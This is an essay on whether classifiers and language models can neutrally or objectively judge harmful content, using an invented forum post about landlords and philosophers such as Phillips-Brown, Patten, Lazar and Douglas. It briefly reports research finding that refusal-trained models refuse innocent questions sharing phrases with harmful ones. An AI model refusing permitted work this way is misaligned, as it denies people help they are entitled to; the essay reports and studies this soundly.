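# Can automated classifiers or language models be neutral arbiters of harmful content?

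## How software comes to judge a post harmful

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images and messages may stay on an online service. People once did nearly all of it by hand, but software now does a large share, mainly because of volume. In *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Feerst put Twitter alone at 500 million posts a day in the early 2020s. Chatbot companies face the same task with users' messages and their models' answers.

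The earliest tools were keyword filters, which blocked listed words, and hash-matching, which compared an upload's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. The digital-rights group EFF, writing in July 2026, traces the wider use of AI to a 2017 Facebook announcement about extremist content, and its spread to 2020, when the pandemic reduced the human workforce. Many tools from those years were classifiers, models that take a piece of content and return a category or a score, such as "hate speech, 0.83". *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that platforms are now turning to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and that Perspective API, long a standard classifier for toxic comments, is closing.

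Whether a classifier or language model can be a neutral judge of harmful content depends on what the software does and on what "neutral" means. A single invented post is enough to illustrate both.

### One post and a classifier

Suppose someone writes on a city forum, "Landlords are parasites. Somebody should do something about them." Some readers will see a familiar way of complaining about rents, while others will see a comparison of people to vermin and a veiled threat.

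The forum's policy, its managers' written rule on which content is forbidden, covers "hateful or threatening posts". The managers had to choose which harms to list, and published lists differ a good deal. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, compared 17 lists and counted four categories in Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, 13 in OpenAI's moderation model and 14 in Meta's Llama Guard 3. The software has no label for a harm outside its list. They found no category in any of the 17 for a child telling a chatbot that someone at home is hurting her. The wording of the categories matters as much as their number. OpenAI's "hate" category concerns hatred based on race, gender, religion, caste and similar traits, so it excludes landlords, but its "harassment" category covers harassing language towards any target and may include them.

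A one-line policy gives little guidance on hard cases, so staff expand it into guidelines. Annotators, the people who label examples, then sort thousands of posts into allowed and forbidden. Say five of them read the landlord post and three mark it forbidden. If the forum goes by majority vote, the post enters the training data as forbidden, with no record of the two dissents. Engineers call these labels ground truth because they treat them as correct when training or scoring a classifier, although the managers chose whose labels count and how to settle a split.

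Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify note in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) that companies change their guidelines but can seldom relabel old examples, so part of the training data may reflect a rule the company has dropped. Feerst's objection is more fundamental. It makes sense to ask how accurately software can tell whether a photograph shows a dog or a muffin because people can agree on the answer, but with hate speech there may be no agreed answer.

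Next, engineers fit a model, using a training program that adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The written policy plays no direct part in this. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, a conventional classifier has to infer the rule from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If most training posts with the word "parasites" carried the forbidden label, the landlord post may score high even though nobody had landlords in mind. The mix of examples also affects the result. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, doubling the share of safe examples under the same written policy made a model more permissive and moved some borderline items from unsafe to safe.

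The landlord post scores 0.74. The system acts only on posts that score above a threshold, which someone has to set. Chance and Chang used a threshold of 0.5 for ShieldGemma, a Google model, and 0.7 for Perspective API. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, took a confidence of 0.8 as the point at which a system might handle a post without a human, and Feerst's illustration uses 95 percent. Scores from different models are not interchangeable, but whoever sets the threshold clearly has a wide range to choose from. The forum would act on the landlord post with a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7, but not with 0.8 or 0.95.

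The forum then decides separately what to do about the post. It can delete or hide the post, warn the author or pass the post to a human reviewer, and its response can vary by country. Feerst gives the example of mass shooting footage, which a service might leave up in the United States and block in Australia to follow each country's law. If the forum deletes the landlord post, the author may appeal, and a person may read it again, this time perhaps with the thread about an eviction in which it appeared. The managers choose whether to offer appeals and whether to use the outcomes in the next round of training.

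### Counting the mistakes

A classifier can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is acceptable content that it wrongly flags, and a false negative is forbidden content that it wrongly leaves alone. Take 1,000 posts, of which 50 break the policy according to the ground truth. That share, 5 percent, is the base rate. An invented classifier might sort them like this:

| | Breaks the policy | Acceptable | Total |
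|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 38 (false positives) | 78 |
| Left alone | 10 (false negatives) | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of forbidden posts that the classifier catches, is 40 of 50, or 80 percent. Precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 40 of 78, or about 51 percent. The false positive rate, the share of acceptable posts that it wrongly flags, is 38 of 950, or 4 percent. The classifier gets 952 of 1,000 posts right, only two more than a program that never flagged anything.

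Precision also depends on the base rate. Suppose only 10 posts in the 1,000 break the policy, while recall and the false positive rate stay as they were. The classifier now catches 8 forbidden posts and wrongly flags about 40 acceptable ones, so five flags in six are mistaken. Egal and Taskin describe a real case in which children routinely say things like "my dad yelled at me", so a classifier sensitive enough to catch disclosures of abuse would also flag thousands of ordinary complaints.

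Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden posts but also produces more false positives, and raising it does the reverse. With an imperfect classifier, somebody has to decide which error to tolerate more of. The error counts are also only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. Deleting the landlord post counts as a mistake or not depending on its label, which was decided by a vote of three to two.

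### The same post and a language model

Before a language model is used to moderate a forum, its developer pretrains it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Nobody labels posts as harmful at this stage, but the model picks up how people write about landlords, vermin and threats. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral distinctions inside seven models, each before and after its later training. They fed the models short scenarios of wrongdoing and used the models' internal activity to compute a direction for each of five moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. These directions lined up with the moral concerns that people had labelled in Reddit posts. The structure was already present after pretraining, and later training altered parts of it. When the researchers pushed the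 internal activity along one of these directions, the models' moral judgements shifted accordingly, which is good evidence that the structure helps cause the answers.

Safety training comes afterwards and teaches the model what to refuse, permit or condemn. A common method is to train on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that models trained this way also learn to associate refusal with harmless phrases that appear in the harmful requests, and then refuse innocent questions that contain them. That finding concerns refusals, not moderation verdicts, but the same phrases could plausibly bias both. OpenAI now also trains its reasoning models directly on the text of its safety policies.

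How much each stage of training contributes is less clear. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through their later training and found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, generally sets the values it expresses, and that subsequent training on preferences between answers rarely changes them. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation (0.88) between the political stances in training data and those of the models, already visible in most models before any fine-tuning. Both the text a developer collects and the example answers it commissions could therefore affect a model's verdict on the landlord post.

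The forum can use such a model in several ways. The simplest is to ask a general model whether a post is hate speech, without defining the term. Mazzoni and Failla treat this as a different task from checking a post against a written rule. The distinction is justified, because here the standard comes from the model's training, and the forum's main choice is which model to ask.

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, show how much room that leaves. They broke 20 definitions of hate speech into 14 elements, recombined them, and tested three models, small by today's standards, with various definitions and with none. Llama-3 tended to flag acceptable posts, and Mistral tended to miss hateful ones. In a first round, Mistral did best either with no definition or with a broad one that covers any content with "malevolent intentions toward a group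 or an individual". Melis and colleagues infer that Mistral's built-in notion of hate is close to plain offensive language. The inference is indirect, and in a second round Mistral scored higher on two of the three test sets with a longer definition that also listed group characteristics, possible consequences and coded forms of hate. The landlord post easily fits the broad definition. It seems not to fit if the attack must also rest on inherent characteristics of the group, but it might qualify again if the definition includes the paper's list of such characteristics, which contains "social status".

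A second option is a guard model, a language model that a developer has trained to flag harmful content, usually against a fixed list of harms. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) established the approach. The team saw no single standard to follow, so they drew up a sample list of six categories. They had Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe models for weaknesses) label 13,997 prompts and responses, then trained a model to output "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that first word serves as the score. A user can put a different list into the prompt, but the model was trained on Meta's. A forum that installs a guard model therefore relies on a policy and labels that someone else produced.

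Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a category called "Unethical Acts" that includes insults, threats and offensive language, so the landlord post could well fall under it. Other Qwen models voted on many of Qwen3Guard's training labels, with a small set of human labels as a reference. Qwen3Guard also has a middle verdict, "controversial", for content on which policies differ, and the user decides whether to count that as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Qwen Team tested both modes on sets of prompts that other organisations had labelled, using F1, which combines precision and recall. Which mode scored higher depended on whose labels were used. The largest version of the model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis set, but 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode on OpenAI's set.

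The forum can also use a policy prompt, which gives the model the moderation policy as text each time it judges a post. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. The developer decides what to do with the result. Changing the policy no longer requires retraining, although OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. If the forum's policy forbids comparing any group of people to parasites, the landlord post should come down. Its first sentence should stay up if the policy protects only characteristics such as race and religion and expressly allows harsh words about occupations.

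The second sentence is harder to judge, because "somebody should do something about them" could be a threat or a call for rent control. Few policies will settle which it is, and as Chance and Chang point out, the model has to resolve whatever the wording leaves open. It does so using what it learned in pretraining and safety training. Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which even swapping paragraphs for bullet points changed a model's performance. OpenAI trained its in-house version by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts, so here too someone chose whose judgement to copy.

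Services often combine these methods. For some subjects, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers tuned for high recall, then sends only the content they flag to the slower model that reads the policy.

### Four things "neutral" can mean

Someone who calls a moderation system neutral may mean that it applies one rule consistently. Such a system gives the landlord post the same verdict on Monday and on Friday, and gives that verdict to any other post that matches it in every respect the rule covers.

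A rule can be enforced consistently and still be lopsided. A forum could enforce, without error, a policy that bans calling landlords "parasites" but allows the word for tenants. People who object to such a policy want a system that favours no side, so that a post about landlords would get the same verdict if it were about tenants.

Others look at the consequences and want a system that harms no side more than another. Suppose the forum bans the word for everyone, and tenants' groups use it ten times as often as owners' groups. Although the rule mentions neither side and the software applies it evenly, tenants' groups lose ten times as many posts.

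In the strictest sense of neutrality, the verdict depends on no values. A neutral judge would measure a post's harmfulness much as a thermometer measures a room's temperature. On this view, the forum's five annotators split three to two because either the three or the two would have made a factual mistake.

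## Philosophical arguments about neutrality

The thermometer comparison sets too strict a standard for neutrality, because a forum that wants harmful posts removed already has a value, and its software exists to serve it. Under a more workable definition, a system is neutral if nothing other than its purpose affects its results. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, proposes such a definition, then argues that search engines and most of the automated systems with power over people's lives cannot meet it.

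### Neutrality relative to an aim

Phillips-Brown's first examples come from outside computing. A guide whose job is to show tourists the local sights takes them instead to shops that pay a commission. A scientist finds evidence that a pandemic virus came from a laboratory and discards it for fear of starting a conflict. Many photocopiers will not copy banknotes. Phillips-Brown counts none of these as neutral under his rule of aim-relative neutrality, which holds that a system is neutral only if no value external to its aim plays a role in how it delivers its results. A lack of neutrality need not be a fault, and few people object to photocopiers that block the copying of banknotes.

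A system's aim here is what makes it the kind of system it is, which can differ from its owner's goal. Google wants to make money from its search engine, but making money isn't part of what makes it a search engine. Phillips-Brown adopts the common view that the aim of a search engine is relevance, so a neutral one would rank pages only by relevance.

Relevance, however, has several dimensions. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane" and the engine finds two pages. A long page explains how hurricanes form and discusses Hurricane Hortense, an unremarkable storm, along with forest fires. A short page covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The long page is more informative, but the short one covers a more salient storm, and tornadoes resemble hurricanes more than fires do. Judging which page is more relevant overall requires weighing informativeness against salience and similarity, and the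 concept of relevance does not determine the weights. Phillips-Brown concludes that the pages are incomparable, meaning that neither is more relevant and they are not equally relevant. The engine must still put one first, so something other than relevance has to settle the order, and the engine is therefore not neutral.

The inference from several dimensions to incomparability is widely accepted, though Phillips-Brown cites philosophers who reject it. If a correct weighting of the dimensions existed, the argument would lose its main premise. But engineers would still have to discover that weighting, and until they did, they would be choosing between candidates much as they do now.

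Phillips-Brown accepts that some searchers' purposes completely determine the weights, but not that all do. Phillips-Brown illustrates the role of purpose with an old story in which a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that that was where the money was. A priest and a would-be robber who typed the same question into a search engine would need different pages. But a child who is merely curious about hurricanes has no particular aspect of them in mind, so her purpose does not determine the order of the results.

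Another suggestion is to choose at random. Suppose a newspaper can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws from the six names, each candidate has the same chance, but the Republican Party is twice as likely as the Democratic Party to get the interview. If it first tosses a coin to pick the party, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one in four chance and each Republican one in eight. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both, and choosing at random doesn't settle which it should prefer.

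This impossibility applies only where pages are incomparable in relevance. For the search "LeBron James", pages about the basketball player are more relevant than Phillips-Brown's professional website on every dimension. An engine that put the philosopher first would be letting an outside value *override* relevance. The European Union accused Google of this when it fined the company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over competitors. An operator can avoid overriding relevance, but where pages are incomparable, an outside value has to *supplement* it, and the operator can only choose which one. For example, some pages that describe methods of suicide may be incomparable in relevance with pages that try to dissuade the reader, and an operator who puts the dissuading pages first uses the preservation of life to settle the order. Critics can reasonably ask whether that was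 the right value to use, but it makes little sense to object that an outside value played a part.

### From relevance to harm

Phillips-Brown applies the argument to algorithms for hiring, foster care and pre-trial detention. He also quotes Mark Zuckerberg's stated goal of being neutral, a remark partly about content moderation, but does not apply the argument to judgements of harm. Applying it to them goes beyond the paper and needs its own defence.

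It works only if harmfulness also has several dimensions and there is no fixed way to weigh them against each other. Plausible dimensions are the severity of the injury, its likelihood, the number of people it might affect, the author's intent and the identity of the target. ("Harmful" both describes and evaluates, so philosophers call it a thick concept.) Two more invented posts on the city forum differ on these dimensions. One gives a landlord's home address and urges readers to go round tonight and frighten him. In the other, a well-meaning tenant claims that carbon monoxide alarms go off for no reason and tells 40,000 readers to take theirs down. The alarm post puts far more people at risk, including children, but only the address post is malicious and singles out one man.

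One could try to rank the posts by expected serious injuries. If the address post carries a 1 in 50 chance that somebody seriously injures the landlord, its expected number is 0.02. If 1 in 100 readers of the alarm post takes the advice, 400 homes lose their alarm, and if each home then has a 1 in 20,000 risk of one serious poisoning, the expected number is also 0.02. This equality depends on value judgments, because the calculation gives no weight to malice or the landlord's fear and counts an assault the same as an accident. If the posts really were equally harmful, another 4,000 readers would make the alarm post worse by raising its figure to 0.022. Yet anyone who hesitated between the posts before would probably still hesitate, which philosophers often take as a sign that two things are incomparable rather than equal.

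The forum could delete both posts. But a classifier that gives every post a single harm score puts them on one scale, and if the only moderator on duty reads the highest-scoring post first, that scale determines whether the landlord or the tenants wait. The aim of removing harm is not enough to decide who should wait.

Other comparisons are easy. A call to burn down an occupied building is more harmful than a rude joke about estate agents, however anyone weighs the dimensions. If the forum left the call up because its author bought advertising, the forum would be putting money ahead of its aim, and the impossibility argument would not excuse that. The argument includes no estimate of how many real posts are as hard to rank as the address and the alarm.

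Phillips-Brown describes two other ways in which an aim can leave results open, and both occur in moderation. An algorithm for foster care might sort children into low, medium and high risk of abuse if they return home. That aim does not determine whether "high" begins at 10, 20 or 50 percent, just as the aim of removing harm does not determine whether the forum should act at 0.5 or 0.8. Setting the threshold also involves inductive risk, the need to decide which errors matter more when the evidence is incomplete. An algorithm for pre-trial detention might combine the risk that a defendant will commit a crime with the risk that the defendant will miss a court date. If one defendant is slightly more likely to commit a crime and another is slightly more likely to miss court, somebody has to weigh one risk against the other. Somebody must also do this for a moderation score that combines threats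 with dangerous advice.

A forum's managers have a good reply to some of this: they can give the software the narrower aim of enforcing the written policy. If the policy ranks threats against identifiable people first, the address post comes first, and the software needs no further value to rank it. The policy then guides the software as the searcher's purpose did in the Sutton story, and this works well for cases the wording covers. For cases it doesn't cover, such as "somebody should do something about them", the model again needs some other basis for its decision.

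The managers also relied on values when they wrote the policy. Phillips-Brown's definition takes a system's aim as given, and he notes that an aim may favour some groups over others. A classifier could therefore be perfectly neutral relative to the aim of enforcing the one-sided ban on "parasites". Anyone who calls a moderation system neutral in this sense needs to say which aim they mean.

### Keeping politics out

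The argument so far has concerned global neutrality, which excludes outside values of every kind. Phillips-Brown contrasts it with local neutrality, which excludes only one specified kind, such as political values. He thinks local neutrality is possible, but he uses an example of two imaginary parties to show that it does not answer every complaint of favouritism.

The P Party is a small party that few people have heard of. A search engine's operators have no political motives, but they give salience a lot of weight, so pages about the P Party rank low and the party becomes even more obscure. The party has grounds for complaint, because the operators could just as well have given salience less weight. Pages about the Q Party also rank low, but they are less relevant than its rivals' pages on any weighting. If the engine's job is to rank by relevance, the Q Party has no comparable complaint.

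The forum's tenants' groups could be in the position of either the P Party or the Q Party. Suppose the managers have no opinion about rents but give great weight to hostile wording and little to practical consequences. Tenants who swear lose their posts, while owners who politely exchange tips on illegal evictions keep theirs. A different weighting, just as faithful to the aim of removing harm, would have reversed this, so the tenants have the same complaint as the P Party. But if tenants' groups simply post more threats with home addresses attached, they will lose more posts under any sensible weighting, like the Q Party. To distinguish these situations, someone would have to do more than count deletions; they would have to score the same posts again under other weightings and see whether the gap closes.

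Phillips-Brown describes a locally neutral search engine whose operators do not try to advantage any party or ideology. But a language model may pick up political stances from its training data, as Ceron and colleagues' results suggest, without anyone intending it. A developer's good intentions are therefore weak evidence that a model is locally neutral.

### The neutral state

Political philosophers were arguing about whether the state should be neutral long before people asked the same of algorithms. Richard Arneson, in *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003), describes state neutrality as an extension of religious tolerance. On this view, a government should not take sides between religions or between other beliefs about what makes a life worth living, which philosophers call conceptions of the good.

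John Rawls distinguished three kinds of neutrality. A procedure is neutral if its defenders can justify it without appeal to moral values, or by appeal only to minimal ones such as impartiality and consistency. A state is neutral in aim if it does not set out to promote one conception of the good over another. It is neutral in effect if its actions do not make any conception more likely to win followers, or if it compensates when they do. Rawls claimed only neutrality of aim for his theory. He thought neutrality of effect was impossible because, as Dai and Xiao recount in *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), institutions such as schools inevitably bias the social climate. Most defenders of state neutrality also set effects aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, although the philosopher Steven Wall has argued that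 they do so too quickly.

Joseph Raz, a liberal who rejected state neutrality, raised a more basic problem. He strictly defined neutrality as helping or hindering the parties equally, and doing so because it is equal. In *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, Iwasa (2010) retells Raz's example of a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay has no dealings with either country but could supply a useful commodity that only one of them lacks. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay must start shipments to stay neutral, but on the ordinary understanding, starting them in the middle of a war would end its neutrality. Whether Uruguay is neutral depends on the baseline for measuring help and harm, and Raz saw no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another. Doing nothing does not avoid the problem. In another of Raz's examples, a father stays out of a quarrel between his children,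 knowing that the older and stronger one will win. A forum that deletes nothing is in much the same position when a large group of users hounds a small one.

Raz's readers disagree about whether he thinks neutrality can be approximated. Dai and Xiao quote his remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", while Iwasa takes him to deny that a state can even approximate it. The readings may be compatible. Once somebody has fixed a baseline, one policy can come closer than another to helping both sides equally, but a critic who started from a different baseline will not accept the comparison.

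Iwasa also uses arithmetic to show that a state can't always be equally distant from what each citizen wants. If two citizens want −4 and 6 units of some good, the state can supply 1, which is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Supplying 1,000 would make the distances nearly equal in proportion, but nobody wants that much. Similarly, a forum whose users want different degrees of strictness could disappoint them almost equally by deleting every post. This is an objection to defining neutrality as equal distance more than to neutrality itself.

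In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten looks for a better definition of neutrality. He first considers neutrality of justification, which a state violates when its fundamental reason for a policy is a judgement about the worth of a particular conception of the good. But a government could establish the majority religion purely to strengthen its own authority. This would satisfy neutrality of both aim and justification, although an established church is a textbook breach of neutrality. Neutrality of effect, by contrast, is too strict. Hardly any policy satisfies it, since even basic liberties make dull and unpopular ways of life harder to sustain.

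Patten's alternative, neutrality of treatment, compares what the state gives to or takes from each side, regardless of the state's motives or the results. Taxing the goods that one way of life uses at 15 percent and those of its rival at 25 percent violates this neutrality even if nobody changes their habits. Opening a public field to any team that signs up does not violate it, even if the town has many softball players and too few cricketers for a match.

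For the forum, equal treatment would mean the same rules, threshold and appeals for tenants and owners. Patten describes three ways a state can achieve equal treatment, and each has a rough counterpart in moderation. The state can stay out of the matter, as a forum might by letting users set their own filters. It can provide things that nearly everyone values, such as a fire brigade or, on a forum, the removal of spam. Or it can give each group its own comparable facility, as a forum would if it banned the insults that each side finds most degrading. People can disagree about what counts as comparable. A general ban on the word "parasites" is formally equal, but tenants could object that they lose the word for their actual complaint, that owners live off other people's work, while owners lose nothing they wanted to say.

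Neutrality may be harder to achieve for software than for states. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, considers neutrality of justification a reasonable goal for law, because law can set outer limits and leave people free to act within them without the state endorsing what they do. On a platform, users can do only what its designers have made possible. The designers therefore have no natural baseline and must decide what to permit, how to rank it and how visible to make it. Lazar adds that permitting something on a platform differs little from endorsing it, since a company that knowingly keeps a feature supplies the means for whatever people do with it. A government can also attribute unequal outcomes to its citizens' free choices, but this excuse is less convincing when a company has selected the options.

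Lazar's point about baselines applies directly to moderation. A forum that acts on no posts has in effect set its threshold at the top of the scale. His point about endorsement is weaker, because a library can lend a book without agreeing with it. He also asserts that a hands-off approach online invariably produces a toxic mess, and gives reasons but no data. He concludes, modestly, that neutrality of justification is harder for algorithms than for law, and that where designers cannot achieve it they should aim for pluralism grounded in liberty, equality and collective self-government.

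Lazar also separates the quality of a decision from the right to make it. Facebook's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's moderation decisions, often reaches reasonable results by what he considers impeccable procedures. But Facebook alone decided to create the board, so in his view it lacks the authority to govern. The forum's users could likewise accept that its software is even-handed and still question the managers' right to judge.

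### What a moderation system could achieve

The forum's prospects differ from one sense of neutrality to the next.

| Sense | What it requires of the forum | Could the forum meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Global | No value outside the aim affects any verdict | Not if the aim is removing harm; nearly, if the aim is enforcing a very precise policy |
| Local | Values of one kind, such as party politics, affect no verdict | In principle, though this is hard to confirm in a trained model |
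| Procedure | Impartiality and consistency alone justify the method | For applying the rules, but not for choosing which harms to list |
| Aim | No rule exists in order to help or hurt one side | Yes |
| Justification | No rule rests on a judgement that one way of life is better | Fairly easily for spam and threats, less so for insults or blasphemy |
| Treatment | Rival groups get the same rules, threshold and appeals | Yes, once the managers settle what counts as the same |
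| Effect | No group ends up worse off | Hardly ever, because groups post different things and most rules cost one of them more |

Phillips-Brown would warn the forum against making any of these its goal. He calls neutrality a false ideal because it is not worth pursuing for its own sake. He also calls it a faulty shield because a company accused of unfairness gains little by claiming to be neutral, when neutrality is often impossible and not good in itself.

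Patten's work suggests an answer to the charge that neutrality is a false ideal. He calls neutrality a "downstream" value, adopted for the sake of something else. The United States, for example, might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway just to keep Sweden's friendship. In Patten's theory, neutrality serves to give people a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions. Phillips-Brown's objection does not refute this kind of neutrality, because nobody claims that it is good in itself. A forum that wants both tenants and owners to take part has a practical reason to keep party politics out of its moderation decisions. The same reason limits how neutral it should be. In Patten's theory, the state owes no neutrality to people who would deny others the opportunity they claim for themselves. On similar grounds, a forum could ban a campaign to drive landlords off the site.

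Researchers can also partly test for local neutrality. *Clash of Languages* (2026) uses pairs of requests, one for and one against the same position, and has a judge rate how even-handed a language model's two answers are. The judge also rates each answer for refusal and hedging, which makes it possible to measure whether a model helps one side readily but adds heavy caveats when helping the other. According to the paper, political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt, so a good result in English does not guarantee one in Spanish. The test covers written answers, but a forum could adapt it by submitting matched posts about landlords and tenants.

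People have to choose the standard of even-handedness that any such test uses. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes standards drawn from interviews with senior experts and a flowchart that uses them to reach a verdict of "approximate neutrality" between the American left and right. Under these standards, refusing to present a perspective that the user asked for counts as a failure of neutrality, a rule that many cautious developers might dispute. The paper does not present its definitions as the only or best ones. Fisher and colleagues, in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), also settle for approximation. Critics can at least read and object to the values in a written standard, which they cannot do with values encoded only in a model's weights.

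A forum that passed a matched test could truthfully tell the tenants who use it that swapping "landlords" for "tenants" in a post did not change its verdicts. It would still owe them an explanation of why it treats swearing as more serious than advice on illegal evictions.

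## Philosophical arguments about objectivity

Suppose the managers tell the tenants that swearing scores higher than eviction tips because swearing is more harmful. They are then claiming that one post really is worse than the other, whatever tenants or owners think, and no longer that they are even-handed. Their claim could be true and still go against one side, just as an accurate land survey can show that one neighbour's fence is in the other's garden. Whether a judgement of harm can be true in this way depends partly on what people mean by "objective".

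### Senses of objectivity

Thomas Nagel's book *The View from Nowhere* (1986) describes people as more objective when their view of something depends less on their own character and position. To judge the landlord post this way, a tenant facing eviction would have to set aside her anger, and an owner his fear. A classifier has no personal stake in rent, but it learned from the labels of people who do, and fitting a model to those labels does not make its judgments less dependent on the labelers' positions.

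Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, sets aside the idea of knowledge that is independent of all human knowers, because nobody can tell which knowledge that would be. She distinguishes eight senses of objectivity that people can check, each a matter of degree. The first two in the table concern interactions with the world, the next three an individual's reasoning, and the last three how a group reaches its results. The right-hand column applies them to the forum.

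| Sense | What makes a result objective | What it would ask of the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulable | People can use the result as a reliable tool | Acting on the scores reliably changes something else, such as the number of assaults |
| Convergent | Independent methods point to the same result | Scores agree with other evidence, such as police reports |
| Detached | Nobody lets a wish replace evidence | Annotators do not call a post a threat because they dislike its author |
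| Value-free | No values enter the reasoning | No step from label to score depends on a value |
| Value-neutral | The judge takes a balanced position among the values in dispute | The guidelines steer between the tenants' and owners' views |
| Procedural | Anyone who follows the procedure gets the same result | A post gets the same score whoever runs the software |
| Concordant | Competent judges agree without discussion | All five annotators choose the same label |
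| Interactive | Judges argue out their disagreements | Users and staff can challenge a label and get it changed |

Software does best on procedural objectivity. Douglas's example is a multiple-choice test, which gets the same mark from anyone who has the key. She points out that a fixed procedure removes individual judgement but leaves values in place, because someone chose what to count and where to set the thresholds. The forum's classifier would give the landlord post 0.74 whichever member of staff ran it, but it would be just as consistent if its labels were absurd.

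Douglas rejects value-freedom as an ideal because scientists who hide their value judgements make them harder to examine. She thinks detachment is enough. In her view, value-neutrality suits disputes in which both sides have a reasonable case, such as conflicts between protecting industrial jobs and preventing environmental damage, but she sees no merit in balancing racist values against others. A forum that sought a midpoint between a group and the people harassing it would make that mistake.

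Annotators can also agree because they share a blind spot, which is why Douglas distinguishes agreement that has survived argument from mere agreement. She draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that a method of inquiry is objective to the degree that criticism can change it. Longino's conditions are recognised channels for criticism, shared standards, a community that responds, and equal intellectual authority. An appeals form would give the forum a recognised channel for criticism. The forum would still fail the condition of responsiveness if successful appeals never altered the guidelines or the training data, and the condition of equal authority if staff could dismiss a tenant's argument because a tenant made it. Critics would also have little to dispute if they saw only a score of 0.74.

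According to Douglas, none of the eight senses of objectivity reduces to another. So a company can show that its classifier is consistent without showing that anyone can correct it.

### Splitting "harmful" into fact and value

One way to get objective verdicts might be for software to detect some neutral property and for people to decide whether that property is bad. Philosophers have long disputed whether this is possible for thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Bernard Williams coined the term, and *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen 2016) gives "kind", "courageous" and "cruel" as examples. "Hateful" is another, since calling a post hateful also condemns it.

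Ordinary disagreements seem to show that the meaning of "hateful" can be split into a factual part and an attitude. A tenant and an owner can agree that the landlord post compares people to parasites and disagree about whether that is wrong. On this view, they agree on the factual part, and only one of them adds the attitude. The view suits non-cognitivists, philosophers who think moral judgements express attitudes instead of stating facts.

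John McDowell argues against the split by considering how an outsider who did not share the attitude would use the word. If the factual part stood on its own, the outsider could learn it and then correctly identify new hateful posts. But hateful posts may have nothing in common except what makes people condemn them. A list of slurs would not be enough to identify them, because the same word can be hateful in one use and not in another. *Disembodied Machine Learning* (Waseem, Lulz and colleagues, 2021) discusses a dataset of offensive language in which nearly every use of the n-word was labeled offensive, although African-American communities have given the word many other meanings. An exception for Black speakers would still leave quotations, song lyrics and hostile imitations to sort out. Each repair to the list seems to require asking what was wrong with the hateful uses.

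Hilary Putnam thought that thick concepts show the limits of any sharp distinction between facts and values. Williams drew the more qualified conclusion that people who share a thick concept can apply it truly or falsely, because features of the world guide its use, but that outsiders need not adopt the concept. On his view, "this post is hateful" could be true among people who use the word in a certain way, without every possible judge having to recognise it as true.

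In *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, Blomberg (2007) reconstructs McDowell's reasoning and objects that it assumes too much about what non-cognitivists must believe. Non-cognitivists can say, for instance, that an outsider needs to understand an attitude but not share it. An atheist can become quite good at predicting what a congregation will find blasphemous. Jokes may also have nothing in common except that people laugh at them, and few philosophers infer from this that funniness is independent of any audience.

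A classifier is an interesting test case because it sorts new posts without, as far as anyone knows, caring about any of them. If it does this well, some function of the text predicts how people use the word "hateful". But engineers found that function by fitting it to the verdicts of people who do care, and they need new labels from those people when usage changes. The classifier's success therefore shows that the verdicts are predictable, but not that anyone could have written a neutral description of hateful content without them.

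The managers can always impose a split by defining "hateful" as "compares a group of people to animals or disease", which gives the software something more factual to detect. But that definition also covers an affectionate post about a team of "busy bees" and misses many posts that nearly everyone would call hateful.

### Making a value-laden claim trustworthy

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), Alexandrova calls claims such as "long commutes are associated with lower well-being" mixed claims, because they report an empirical relation but at least one of its terms is defined by a value judgement. "Posts that compare people to vermin harm the people they describe" is also a mixed claim, because "harm" is defined by a value judgement. A harm score is built on such a definition.

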